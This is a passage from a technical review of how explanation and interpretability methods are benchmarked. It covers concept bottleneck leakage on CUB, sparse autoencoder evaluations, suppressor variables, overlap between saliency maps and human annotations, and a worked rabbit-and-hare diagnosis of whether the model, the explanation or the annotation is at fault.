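The usual test is CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reports its use in 72 of 123 papers on these models. For each photograph, one annotator recorded which of 312 attributes were present. Most researchers use a processed version with 112 concepts, in which a majority vote gives every photograph of a species the same labels. If most photographs of a species show a red wing, all of them are labelled "red wing", including any in which a branch hides the wing.

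Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, point out that a network can reach 100% concept accuracy by recognising the species and looking up its labels for all 112 concepts, without examining the wing. These species-wide labels agree with the annotators' records for individual photographs in only about 82% of cases, or 84% where the annotator was certain. A network that reported exactly what the annotators saw would therefore score about 82% against the species-wide labels. The CBM in the audit scored about 95% against those labels but only 81% against the records for each photograph.

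To test how well the concepts alone can identify a species, they then trained three kinds of classifier on the annotators' records for each photograph, without the photographs. The best classifier named the right species 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. The CBM was almost twice as accurate as that classifier, and so was a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept internally as a vector but shows the user one score.

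| Model | Concept labels | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy from scores alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | Same for whole species | 94.8% | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| CEM | Same for whole species | 94.9% | 76.9% | 69.7% |
| CBM | For each photograph | 80.2% | 58.2% | 57.2% |
| CEM | For each photograph | 79.8% | 67.5% | 52.2% |

For the last column, Saralajew and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on the concept scores. With labels for each photograph, the CEM loses 15 points of accuracy. A classifier trained on the CEM's internal vectors recovers the full accuracy, so those vectors contain the missing information, but the user can't see it.

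### Valid information in the wrong place

Accuracy above 37.5% doesn't prove that anything is wrong. The reference comes from a single annotator's yes-or-no records, but a network can detect how curved a beak is, not only whether it is curved. The list also omits features that distinguish species, and any extra accuracy a network gains from using them is legitimate.

Whether the explanation is also right depends on where this information enters the prediction. Researchers use the term *leakage* for a concept's internal representation containing information that doesn't belong to the concept. If $C_i$ is the true value of concept $i$, $\hat{C}_i$ its representation in the model, and $Y$ the label, there is leakage about the label when

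$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

where the mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity tells us about another. Suppose ten species have red wings. The fact that a wing is red can't distinguish between them. But if the model gives one of these species a "red wing" score of 0.83 and another 0.91, the part that predicts the label can learn to tell them apart by the score. The prediction may rest on sound evidence, such as the shape of the head, but a user who reads "red wing: 0.91" will misunderstand it.

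To find out how such information gets into the scores, Saralajew and colleagues varied how much of the image each score could use. They trained these networks only to predict concepts, then trained a linear classifier to identify the species from the scores.

| What each concept score can use | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
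| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

They conclude that most of the species information comes from outside the local patch. But some of the drop must occur because a small patch also hides real evidence about shape and pattern. The 43% is also not strictly comparable with the 37.5% reference, because this network learned from species-wide labels. With labels for each photograph, it reached 25%.

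Small patches also show where a score comes from. With species-wide labels, the patch that determined the score was close to the right place for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The network often predicted the colour of the body or wings from the head, which identifies the species best. With labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% and 46%, so the head bias came largely from the annotations.

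The CEM failed a different test, in which Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes. The concept's score fell by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. The blurring still changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) found similar problems in CBMs built on an already trained network. The concepts that mattered most to a prediction were often absent from the image, and the maps for those present often covered the whole bird.

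The concept scores agree with the list 95% of the time, partly because the model puts unlisted evidence under listed names. This is the reverse of a faithful saliency map getting a low score.

### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If a list of animal attributes omits "scales", a model restricted to that list will struggle to recognise reptiles, so it needs some way to use the missing information.

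Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. First, the representation must contain everything in the input $X$ that helps predict the label and is missing from the listed concepts $C$. If $R$ is the part of the representation that holds this remainder,

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C).$$

Second, what the model knows about each listed concept must stay in a separate component, which a user can correct without disturbing the rest.

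In one experiment on CUB with only 22 concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga trained a model with 500 additional free units and penalized it for naming the wrong species after all 22 concepts had been set to their true values. It reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model restricted to the concepts, and the two models predicted the concepts about equally well (AUROC 0.937 and 0.939). For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five units with the largest weights were the same in both models, nearly as many as between two training runs of the restricted model (4.5). Without the penalty, only 2.0 were the same.

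This is good evidence that a model can use unlisted information and still use the listed concepts much as a restricted model does. But none of these measures shows whether the score for "red wing" comes from the wing. If the 22 concepts had the usual species-wide labels, both models could have predicted them from the bird's head. That might also explain how the restricted model reached 47.6% with 22 concepts when the annotators' records for 112 concepts supported only 37.5%.

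The two positions are closer than they seem, because Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be necessary. They want to know where the extra accuracy comes from before anyone credits it to the concepts. Leakage could reasonably count as valid unlisted information if it enters through a separate channel, the listed scores still respond to their own evidence, and the unlisted feature also helps prediction outside the dataset. The CUB results don't show whether the last condition holds. A network given the whole image could use the rest of the bird or the lake behind it, and the patch experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

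A leakage score can't show whether the list is incomplete either. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), an incomplete list and an unsuitable final classifier both lower accuracy and increase leakage. For example, if a species has either a crest or a white throat but never both, a linear classifier can't express the rule even though both concepts are on the list. Training can then lead the model to encode extra information about the species in its concept scores.

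Skirzyński and colleagues generate their own data, which makes it possible to separate these causes. Their benchmark contains pictures of two types of fictional robot, the Glorp and the Drent, and a known rule sets the type based on body parts such as the feet. Researchers can leave a relevant part off the concept list and see what the model does. They still have to check what the model learned, because more than one decision rule may fit the same pictures.

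### Why a correct list of features can lose

Nobody has to write a concept list for a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), because it learns its own. A language model represents each word or piece of a word internally as a long vector of numbers. Many researchers think this vector is roughly a sum of directions, one for each concept present. At the word "Canada", these might include "country", "North America" and "starts with C". An SAE tries to recover the directions by approximating the vector $x$ as

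$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is a learned direction, $z_j \geq 0$ is its strength, $b$ is a constant, and most of the $z_j$ are zero. The learned entries are called *latents*, to distinguish them from the model's true features. The average number of active latents is L0.

Since nobody knows the true features of a language model, researchers have often compared SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct $x$ at a given L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this method on artificial vectors built from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. They built a correct SAE, whose latents were exactly the true features, and trained another in the usual way. With L0 set to 5, the trained SAE's latents were mixtures of features, but its mean squared error was 2.73, lower than the correct SAE's 4.88.

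A made-up case with two features, $f_1 = (1, 0)$ and $f_2 = (0, 1)$, shows why. The features often occur together, but the SAE can use only one latent at a time. The correct SAE has the latents $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, while the mixed one has $(1, 0)$ and the diagonal $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$.

| Features present | Share of inputs | Squared error, correct SAE | Squared error, mixed SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
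| $f_1$ only | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| $f_2$ only | 25% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **0.50** | **0.125** |

When both features are present, the correct SAE can represent only one of them. The mixed SAE represents both with its diagonal latent, which increases its error only when $f_2$ occurs alone. Training would mix the features even if it started from the correct SAE, because tilting each correct latent ten degrees towards the other already reduces the average error from 0.50 to 0.34. If both latents could be active at once, the correct SAE would make no error.

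Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observed the same drift in a model with five features, where an SAE that started out correct began mixing features during training because its L0 was 1.8 instead of 2. They also found that features that rarely occur together get mixed with a negative sign. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a little "not Harry Potter".

For a real language model, the right L0 is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the L0 at which the latents' directions overlap least. This method found the right L0 in their artificial data. In the language model Gemma-2-2b, the latents also did best on a separate test at the L0 it picked. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. If so, SAEs have been getting better reconstruction scores by mixing features.

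### A perfect SAE in the middle of the ranking

Besides reconstruction, SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests, measures whether latents are useful for particular tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked several of these tests on artificial data from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which has 16,384 known features, many correlated or arranged in hierarchies. The audit covered 35 trained SAEs with 4,096 latents each, and a "perfect oracle" that returned the 4,096 most frequent features exactly.

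One test, *spurious correlation removal* (SCR), starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one that learned to recognise doctors from examples in which every doctor was a man. The tester switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. With ten latents switched off, the usual setting, the perfect oracle ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

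Chanin doesn't explain this result. One likely reason is that a single latent in the oracle represents the unwanted feature, so the other nine latents that the tester switches off represent something else. An SAE that spreads the feature over several latents may do better on the test.

Chanin also compared each test's scores with the true quality of the SAEs, measured by pairing latents with true features and averaging how closely their directions agree. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 means the test ranks the SAEs in the correct order and 0 means its ranking has no correlation with their true quality.

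| Test | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | 0.82 |
| SCR, 10 latents switched off | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents switched off | −0.64 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents switched off | −0.03 |

*Sparse probing* tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept. The concepts here were combinations of features, some outside the SAE's range. *Targeted probe perturbation* tests whether switching off the latents for one concept leaves related concepts unaffected. With 500 latents switched off on a real language model, its scores and those of SCR fell as the SAE trained, which would suggest that an untrained SAE is better.

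Chanin recommends abandoning SCR and targeted probe perturbation. Sparse probing is better but not very sensitive, since almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features while their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. These figures come from data designed so that every feature is a direction, and SCR's correlation with quality varied between 0.90 and −0.10 across versions of the data. Even so, a test that ranks a perfect answer below eleven imperfect ones isn't a reliable way to choose between SAEs.

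### When the SAE really is wrong

A flaw in the benchmark doesn't show that the SAEs are good. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated vectors from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the SAEs exactly the right number of latents and the right L0, so a wrong setting can't be blamed for the kind of mixing that too low an L0 causes.

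In one version, all features were equally common. An SAE design called TopK found 99.9% of them, so finding them was possible. Three other designs found almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variation in the vectors. One of them, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200. In a more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. Here the low recovery scores are correct, because the data were generated from the listed features and the SAEs missed most of them.

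Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models while holding parts of the SAEs at or near random values. These restricted SAEs scored almost as well as normal ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for free-text descriptions and 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing. The free-text test therefore passes latents that learned much less than they should have, unlike Broden, which could fail a meaningful unit because its list had no word for it.

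The restricted SAEs were only partly random. The version that matched normal SAEs on description scores had to keep each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. A direction at that limit can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a true feature. The SAE could also learn when each latent should be active, which is what the descriptions predict. So a good description score is weak evidence that an SAE found the right directions, but the descriptions may still be accurate.

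*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) evaluates sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a real model by first building a good list of features for one task. The task was to complete sentences such as "After Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a coat to", with the answer "Ann". The researchers knew which concepts matter for this task and computed a direction for each one in the small language model GPT-2. These supervised features approximated the model's internal vectors very well, and changing them changed the model's answers as expected. SAEs also found understandable features for the task, but these controlled the model less well.

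This list is also fixed in advance, but the researchers tested it on the model before using it as a standard, so there is evidence that GPT-2 relies on the concepts in it. The list also shows how much control is achievable, which makes the SAEs' weaker control a real shortcoming. The SAEs could omit a concept that affected the answer when others had slightly larger values, and they could split a simple yes-or-no concept into many small latents that were harder to interpret. Omitting a concept the model uses is clearly an error. Splitting is less clearly one, because several narrow latents may together describe the model correctly. Whether they lose points depends on whether the score allows more than one right answer.

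## Must a correct explanation fit the task as well as the model?

So far, an explanation has counted as right if it shows what the model relies on. Some researchers think this standard is wrong, or at least incomplete. They argue that a model may need a feature that contains no information about the label, and that an accurate account of the model can then mislead people about the task.

### A feature that predicts nothing by itself

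The argument rests on suppressor variables. Suppose the label $y$ and the noise $n$ are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A model receives two features, $x_1 = y + n$ and $x_2 = n$. The four combinations of $y$ and $n$ are equally likely.

| Label $y$ | Noise $n$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
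| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Someone who knows only $x_2$ can do no better than chance, because each of its values occurs once with each label. Someone who knows only $x_1$ can be sure of the label when $x_1$ is 2 or −2 but not when it is 0, and so can be right at most 75% of the time. A model that computes $x_1 - x_2$ is always right, but it needs $x_2$ to remove the noise from $x_1$.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives the general version, $x_1 = a_1 y + d_1 n$ and $x_2 = d_2 n$. The weights that recover the label are $1/a_1$ for $x_1$ and $-d_1/(a_1 d_2)$ for $x_2$. If $a_1 = d_2 = 1$ and $d_1 = 3$, the weights are 1 and −3, so $x_2$ has the larger weight in magnitude even though it is unrelated to the label.

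In their medical example, a blood marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A clinician who sees that the model uses sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

Wilming and colleagues define two sets of important features: those associated with the label, which include only $x_1$, and those that influence the model, which include both $x_1$ and $x_2$. An explanation's benchmark score depends on which set is used as the mask. In the second case in the table, $x_1$ is 0, so the whole prediction comes from $x_2$ if contributions are measured from zero. An explanation that attributes the prediction entirely to $x_2$ has a mass accuracy of 0 if the mask contains only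 $x_1$, and 1 if it contains both features. Over all four cases, such explanations have an average mass accuracy of 1/3 against the narrower mask, ignoring the signs of the contributions.

### The case for association with the label

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that an explanation should give importance only to features that are statistically associated with the label. They call this the *statistical association property*. If $e_j$ is the importance of feature $x_j$, then

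$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y,$$

where $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of".

They argue from how people use explanations. A scientist looking for causes of a disease would waste time on $x_2$. A bank customer who changed a suppressor to get a better credit score would be no more likely to repay the loan. An expert might reject a sound model because its explanation highlights something unrelated to the disease. *Feature salience* (2026) similarly argues that a model that uses a watermark on photographs only to remove noise hasn't learned a shortcut, although its saliency map may look as if it had.

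Popular explanation methods don't have this property. Haufe and colleagues list the gradient, LIME, integrated gradients and SHAP (a family of methods that includes KernelSHAP) among those that can give importance to suppressors. Removal tests can't detect the problem, because removing $x_2$ lowers the best model's accuracy from 100% to 75%, so an explanation that highlights $x_2$ scores well. Using a simple model doesn't solve the problem either. Anyone can read the weights 1 and −1, but can't tell from them that one feature carries the signal and the other only corrects it.

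One remedy for linear models is to report each feature's covariance with the model's output instead of the feature's weight. In the example, this covariance is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. A brain-imaging study, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, used this method and justified it with almost the same example.

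Testing features one at a time misses those that are informative only in combination, as Martin and Haufe (2026) acknowledge in *cc-Shapley*. The two features multiplied together in Akhavan Rahnama's synthetic dataset are an example. Testing features together, however, makes the suppressors count as informative again.

Martin and Haufe illustrate this with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. Their formula for the measured glucose is

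$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise. Suppose two patients both measure 133. The first ate 20 grams of carbohydrate, so the formula predicts 93 without diabetes and 133 with it. The second ate 120 grams, and it predicts 133 without diabetes. A good model will diagnose only the first patient.

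A *Shapley value* averages how much a feature changes the prediction when added to different sets of the other features. Breakfast has a negative value when $C$ is high, as if a big breakfast protected against diabetes. Martin and Haufe propose a version that treats the other features as if someone had set them to their values, instead of observing them. Setting a patient's glucose would break its link with diabetes, so breakfast would no longer help predict the disease. Breakfast's value becomes zero, and the correction for breakfast counts towards the importance of glucose. But the calculation requires knowing which variables cause which. It also assumes that each variable means the same thing throughout the data, which isn't true of a pixel.

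### T and L shapes on noise

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built an image benchmark, *XAI-TRIS*, on the data-based standard. It has four tasks. Each image is 64 × 64 pixels and contains a T, an L or both, and each shape is made of four blocks.

| Task | Class 0 | Class 1 | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | T at the top left, added to the background | L at the bottom right, added to the background | Both positions |
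| Multiplicative | The same T, but it scales the background | The same L, but it scales the background | Both positions |
| Rigid | T anywhere, in any of four rotations | L anywhere, in any of four rotations | The shape in the picture |
| XOR | T and L both added or both subtracted | One added and the other subtracted | Both shapes |

For the first two tasks, the mask includes the empty position because a missing T is as informative as a visible L. Each task has three backgrounds: independent noise in every pixel, smoothed noise, and photographs. Smoothing creates suppressors because it makes the noise just outside a shape resemble the noise inside it, so a network can use the outer pixels to estimate and subtract the noise inside.

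Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 pictures for each of the 12 combinations and tested 16 explanation methods on up to three kinds of network. The networks' average accuracy ranged from 85.8% to 100%. In most cases, explanations scored worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise. On the rigid and XOR tasks with smoothed noise, nearly every method did worse than a simple edge detector that doesn't use the network, probably because a smooth background has few edges of its own.

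Clark and colleagues plausibly attribute the lower scores to suppressors, but fainter shapes could also make explanations worse. They adjusted the strength of the shapes until the networks were accurate enough, so the weight of the shapes in the multiplicative task was 0.64 on independent noise and only 0.04 on smoothed noise. In the XOR task, the weight was 0.1 on both backgrounds.

The XOR task doesn't fit the benchmark's definition of importance. Clark and colleagues describe its mask as equivalent to the set of pixels associated with the label. But the T and the L are each added in half the pictures of each class and subtracted in the other half, so none of their pixels is associated with the label on its own. A mask that strictly followed the definition would be empty. Clark and colleagues also count features that determine the label by construction, which is reasonable but requires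 knowing how the data were made.

If a network uses the background to remove noise, even a perfectly faithful saliency map loses points. This penalty is appropriate only if the reader wants to find the shapes.

### What an auditor needs to know

The data-based standard can't replace model reliance in a model audit. Suppose the model $x_1 - x_2$ selects job applicants, where $x_1$ is a test score and $x_2$ is the applicant's recorded sex. The label is later job performance, and one sex scores higher on the test for reasons unrelated to the job. Two applicants who both score 0 get opposite decisions if their recorded sex differs. An explanation that gave no importance to sex would hide this from an auditor.

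The model also accepts half the applicants of each sex, so its decisions are independent of sex overall. Haufe and colleagues stress that in such cases a model may give weight to a protected attribute only to remove its influence on another feature. The auditor needs to know both facts, but neither $x_2$'s weight of −1 nor its covariance of 0 shows both.

An explanation can also satisfy the statistical association property while highlighting a feature the model ignores. If the application includes a reference that perfectly predicts performance, but the model gives it a weight of zero, its covariance with the output is still 1, the same as for the test score. Deleting the reference would not change the output. Haufe and colleagues call association a necessary but not sufficient condition, so a benchmark that checks only association can't show whether the model uses the features an explanation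 highlights.

Statisticians have discussed a related choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". Some methods replace a feature's value without regard to the other features. In the hiring example, they might combine a test score of 2 with a recorded sex of −1, a combination that never occurs in the data and gives an output of 3. Other methods use only replacements that fit the remaining features. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the first kind describes the model's mechanism and the second describes associations in the data. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) recommends the first kind for auditing and debugging, and *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) recommends it for checking fairness.

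Being true to the data in this sense doesn't guarantee the statistical association property. When the test score is 0, the applicant's sex determines the label, so a method that takes the score into account will identify sex as informative. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes several meanings of "unimportant" and evaluates the same importance scores under each.

The two sides disagree less than their definitions suggest. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want to know every feature a model uses, for instance to remove the unused ones. They also accept that no single explanation can serve developers, doctors and regulators. But they don't think a method that only describes the model should be offered as a tool for discovery or treatment.

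### Agreement with people as a property of the model

Agreement with people can also be a goal in itself. A clinician may prefer a model that uses accepted signs of a disease because she can check those signs herself and notice when the model misreads one. Haufe and colleagues suggest that a radiologist would probably trust a cancer diagnosis based on tissue she also considers cancerous. They add that experts can wrongly reject a correct explanation when a model uses a pattern nobody knows about yet. A preference for accepted signs would have counted against the survival model that used the tissue around breast tumours.

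Fitting the task is a requirement for the model, so it needs a different test from the one for explanation methods. A model can fail it even if its explanations directly produce its predictions. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, built such a network, which multiplies each pixel by a coefficient and adds up the results. One version classified accurately, but its coefficients located the target objects hardly better than chance.

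In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan score models by how well their saliency maps overlap with human annotations. They average the IoU or pointing game score over a whole dataset, assuming the saliency maps are accurate enough to describe the model.

This worked in a controlled test. Researchers added a small square to images of handwritten digits and trained two networks, one on data where the square's colour indicated the digit and one where the colour was random. The highest point of the saliency map was on the digit in 4.8% of images for the first network and 69.9% for the second. Randomising the colours lowered the first network's accuracy from 99.6% to 46.1%, which confirmed that it had relied on the square.

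The results are harder to interpret when people accept several kinds of evidence. Bang and colleagues trained three networks the same way to recognise smiles and compared their Grad-CAM maps with outlines of different parts of the face.

| Network | Accuracy | Highest point on the mouth | Highest point on the nose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 84% | 2% |
| B | 92% | 0.2% | 54% |
| C | 93% | 39% | 30% |

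If only the mouth counts as valid evidence, network B looks as bad as another network, which scored 0% after Bang and colleagues deliberately trained it to associate smiling with black hair. But a smile changes the whole face, and they consider the cheeks and eyes valid evidence too. Grad-CAM is also coarse, and the nose is next to the mouth, so the networks may differ less than they appear to in the table.

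Bang and colleagues' largest experiment covered 195 networks trained on ImageNet, with 1 to 200 million parameters, and used the dataset's object boxes as annotations. Some accurate networks had low overlap, and some less accurate ones had high overlap. The choice between IoU and the pointing game hardly affected the ranking (a rank correlation of 0.90), but the saliency method mattered a great deal. IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with the plain gradient and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, which they could use on only 150 of the networks. Transformers, which process an image in patches, scored lower than convolutional networks. They warn against comparing the two types, because gradient maps of transformers tend to highlight rectangular patches.

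Bang and colleagues found no relationship between a network's overlap and how well it adapted to new images. They reused the networks to classify CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures, after one training example per class. If overlap measured sound reasoning, networks with more of it might be expected to adapt better, so the result does not support using overlap as a general measure of a model's quality. However, this is only one test, and most CIFAR-100 pictures contain a single object, so a network has less context to rely on.

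Averaging maps removes occasional errors but not consistent ones, such as a method's tendency to outline objects. Fine-tuning can also move a network's maps into the masks without necessarily changing what the network relies on. A clinic that wants a model to use accepted signs therefore has to test whether the model relies on them, as well as how much its maps overlap with the masks.

### Does a more correct explanation help anyone?

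All of these standards assume that a more correct explanation is more useful. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 people in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. Participants saw wavy curves where a short peak meant class A and a short valley meant class B. The curves contained many other peaks and valleys of similar size, so a coloured highlight showed which one counted. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted a simulated classifier's answers for 20 more without feedback. For some groups, Baer and colleagues shifted the highlight so that it only partly covered the peak or valley that counted.

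| Overlap of the highlight with the right place | Mean accuracy of predictions | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. With an overlap of 70% or less, participants did clearly worse than with a perfect highlight, and none of them got more than 75% right. The comparison between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive. The estimated loss was 6.6 points, but the data fit anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. A benchmark could rank two methods by a difference in overlap of this size without anyone knowing whether it matters to users.

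Even among the 51 participants shown a perfect highlight, only 23 got at least 80% right, and 11 of those 23 couldn't describe the pattern correctly. Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the group with 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the classifier worked, although their predictions were barely better than chance.

The study can't show whether the model-based or the data-based standard is more useful, because the simulated classifier always used the right evidence and gave the right answer. A correct highlight was therefore correct about both the classifier and the task. Baer and colleagues propose varying the two separately in future work, but the result would depend on what people were asked. Someone predicting the answers of the model $x_1 - x_2$ could reach 100% accuracy with both features but only 75% with $x_1$ alone, so that test would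 favour an explanation that includes the suppressor. Asking people what is associated with the disease would favour an explanation that leaves it out.

### Which standard answers which question

The right answer about $x_2$ therefore depends on what the reader wants to know.

| Question | Standard | Does $x_2$ deserve credit? |
|---|---|---|
| What would change the model's output? | Model reliance | Yes |
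| Which features are informative about the label by themselves? | Association with the label | No |
| Which features add information to the others? | Association with the label, given the other features | Yes |
| What could someone change to alter the real outcome? | Causal effect on the label | No, and neither does $x_1$ |
| Does the model use evidence that experts accept? | Model reliance, compared with the annotation | It depends on the experts |

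Association isn't enough for choosing a treatment. In the medical example, the disease raises the marker, so the marker is a good indicator of the disease, but lowering it wouldn't cure anyone.

For the last question, the annotation has to include everything the experts would accept. A doctor who routinely adjusts a blood marker for the patient's sex would approve of a model that does the same, but if the annotation listed only the marker, the model's use of sex would count as an error.

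## How can one tell whether the model, the explanation or the annotation is at fault?

A low score alone doesn't show whether the model, the explanation or the annotation is at fault, which is the blame problem. An evaluator who can change the inputs and train new models can usually narrow down the cause with five tests.

| Test | Result | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the label from simple statistics | They predict it well | High accuracy as proof that the model uses the annotated evidence |
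| | They predict it badly | Those statistics as the model's whole decision rule |
| Change the annotated region and the rest separately | Only the annotated region matters | Reliance on outside evidence as the cause of the low score |
| | The rest matters too | The annotation as a full account of what the model uses |
| Compare these effects with the map | They match | The map as the main cause |
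| | They differ | A faithful map |
| Train a new model without the annotated region | It does well | The annotation as a full list of the useful evidence |
| | It does no better than guessing | Outside evidence that this kind of model can learn from alone |
| Test on data where a suspected shortcut no longer holds | Accuracy stays high | Heavy dependence on that shortcut |
| | Accuracy falls | A faultless model, if nothing else in the data changed |

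### Rabbits, hares and burrows

Suppose a network tells rabbits from hares in wildlife camera photographs with 94% accuracy. Annotators outlined the animal in each picture. On 200 photographs of rabbits, a saliency method puts 25% of its attribution on the animal, 62% on the entrance to a burrow and 13% elsewhere, so its mass accuracy is 0.25. Rabbits dig burrows and hares don't, so a burrow could be valid evidence. But each camera prints a strip of data along the bottom of the picture, and most of the rabbit photographs come from a different make of camera, so the strip could be a shortcut.

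The evaluator starts with the easiest test and trains a logistic regression on the brightness, contrast and colour of each photograph. The regression gets 57% right, where guessing would give 50%, so these statistics can't account for the network's accuracy. The graph dataset PATTERN, in which a network has to find the nodes that belong to a planted pattern, fails this check. *PATTERN Can Be Solved from Memory* (2026) reports that picking the nodes with the most edges gives an accuracy of 79.8%, and a logistic regression on each node's number of edges reaches 85.2%. A network with similar accuracy may not have learned anything else about the pattern.

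Next, the evaluator replaces parts of each rabbit photograph with grass from an empty one, swaps the data strip for one from the other make of camera, and records the network's score for "rabbit".

| Part replaced | Mean score for "rabbit" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.92 | |
| Animal | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Burrow | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Data strip | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Remaining background | 0.90 | 0.02 |
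| Everything except the animal | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Whole picture | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The animal accounts for 0.18 of the 0.60 fall in the score, or 30%, and the burrow for 63%. The map's shares were 25% and 62%, so it is nearly right, and even a perfect map would have a mass accuracy of only 0.30. If replacing the animal had lowered the score by 0.50 and replacing everything else had lowered it by 0.10, a faithful map would have had a mass accuracy of 0.83, and the map would be at fault.

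These percentages are meaningful only because the separate falls for the animal and the rest of the picture (0.18 and 0.42) add up to the fall for the whole picture. They wouldn't if the evidence in the two parts were redundant or worked only in combination.

The size of the replaced area matters too, so the evaluator also replaces random patches of grass as large as the animal. This lowers the score by only 0.01. *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026) used the same control on photographs in which people had marked the evidence for labels such as "symmetric". Deleting the marked regions had a much larger effect than deleting random regions of the same area. Some masks that covered too much caused even larger drops, although they matched the human markings less closely. A large drop therefore shows that a region contains something the model uses, but it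 doesn't show that the region's outline is right.

The evaluator then trains a new network on photographs with the animal covered by a rectangle of random size, so that the cover's shape doesn't reveal the species. The new network gets 88% right, so there is enough evidence outside the outlines to do the task well. Another network, trained on the data strips alone, gets 80% right.

Finally, the evaluator collects 400 photographs from a second reserve, where both species were photographed with the same make of camera. The original network gets 364 right (91%), so it doesn't depend much on the strip. However, 40 of these photographs show a hare near a burrow, and the network gets only 22 of those right (55%), compared with 342 of the other 360 (95%).

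The score is therefore low mainly because the annotation omits the burrow. The map is close to correct. The network is separately at fault because it does little better than guessing when a hare passes a burrow. If hares often passed burrows where the network was going to be used, the burrow would be a shortcut, and the map would have exposed a serious problem with the network.

### What retraining can't show

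In this example, a network can learn a lot from the data strip, but the original network hardly used it. Retraining shows only what information is available in the data, because a new model can learn a different decision rule. To find out what the original model used, one has to change that model's inputs.

*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) tested networks that sort brain scans into four classes. Removing the background lowered their accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points, while removing the brain reduced it to between 25.8% and 40.3%, where guessing would give 25%. The networks therefore relied mostly on the brain, even though simple classifiers trained on the background alone showed that it contained strong information about the class and could have served as evidence.

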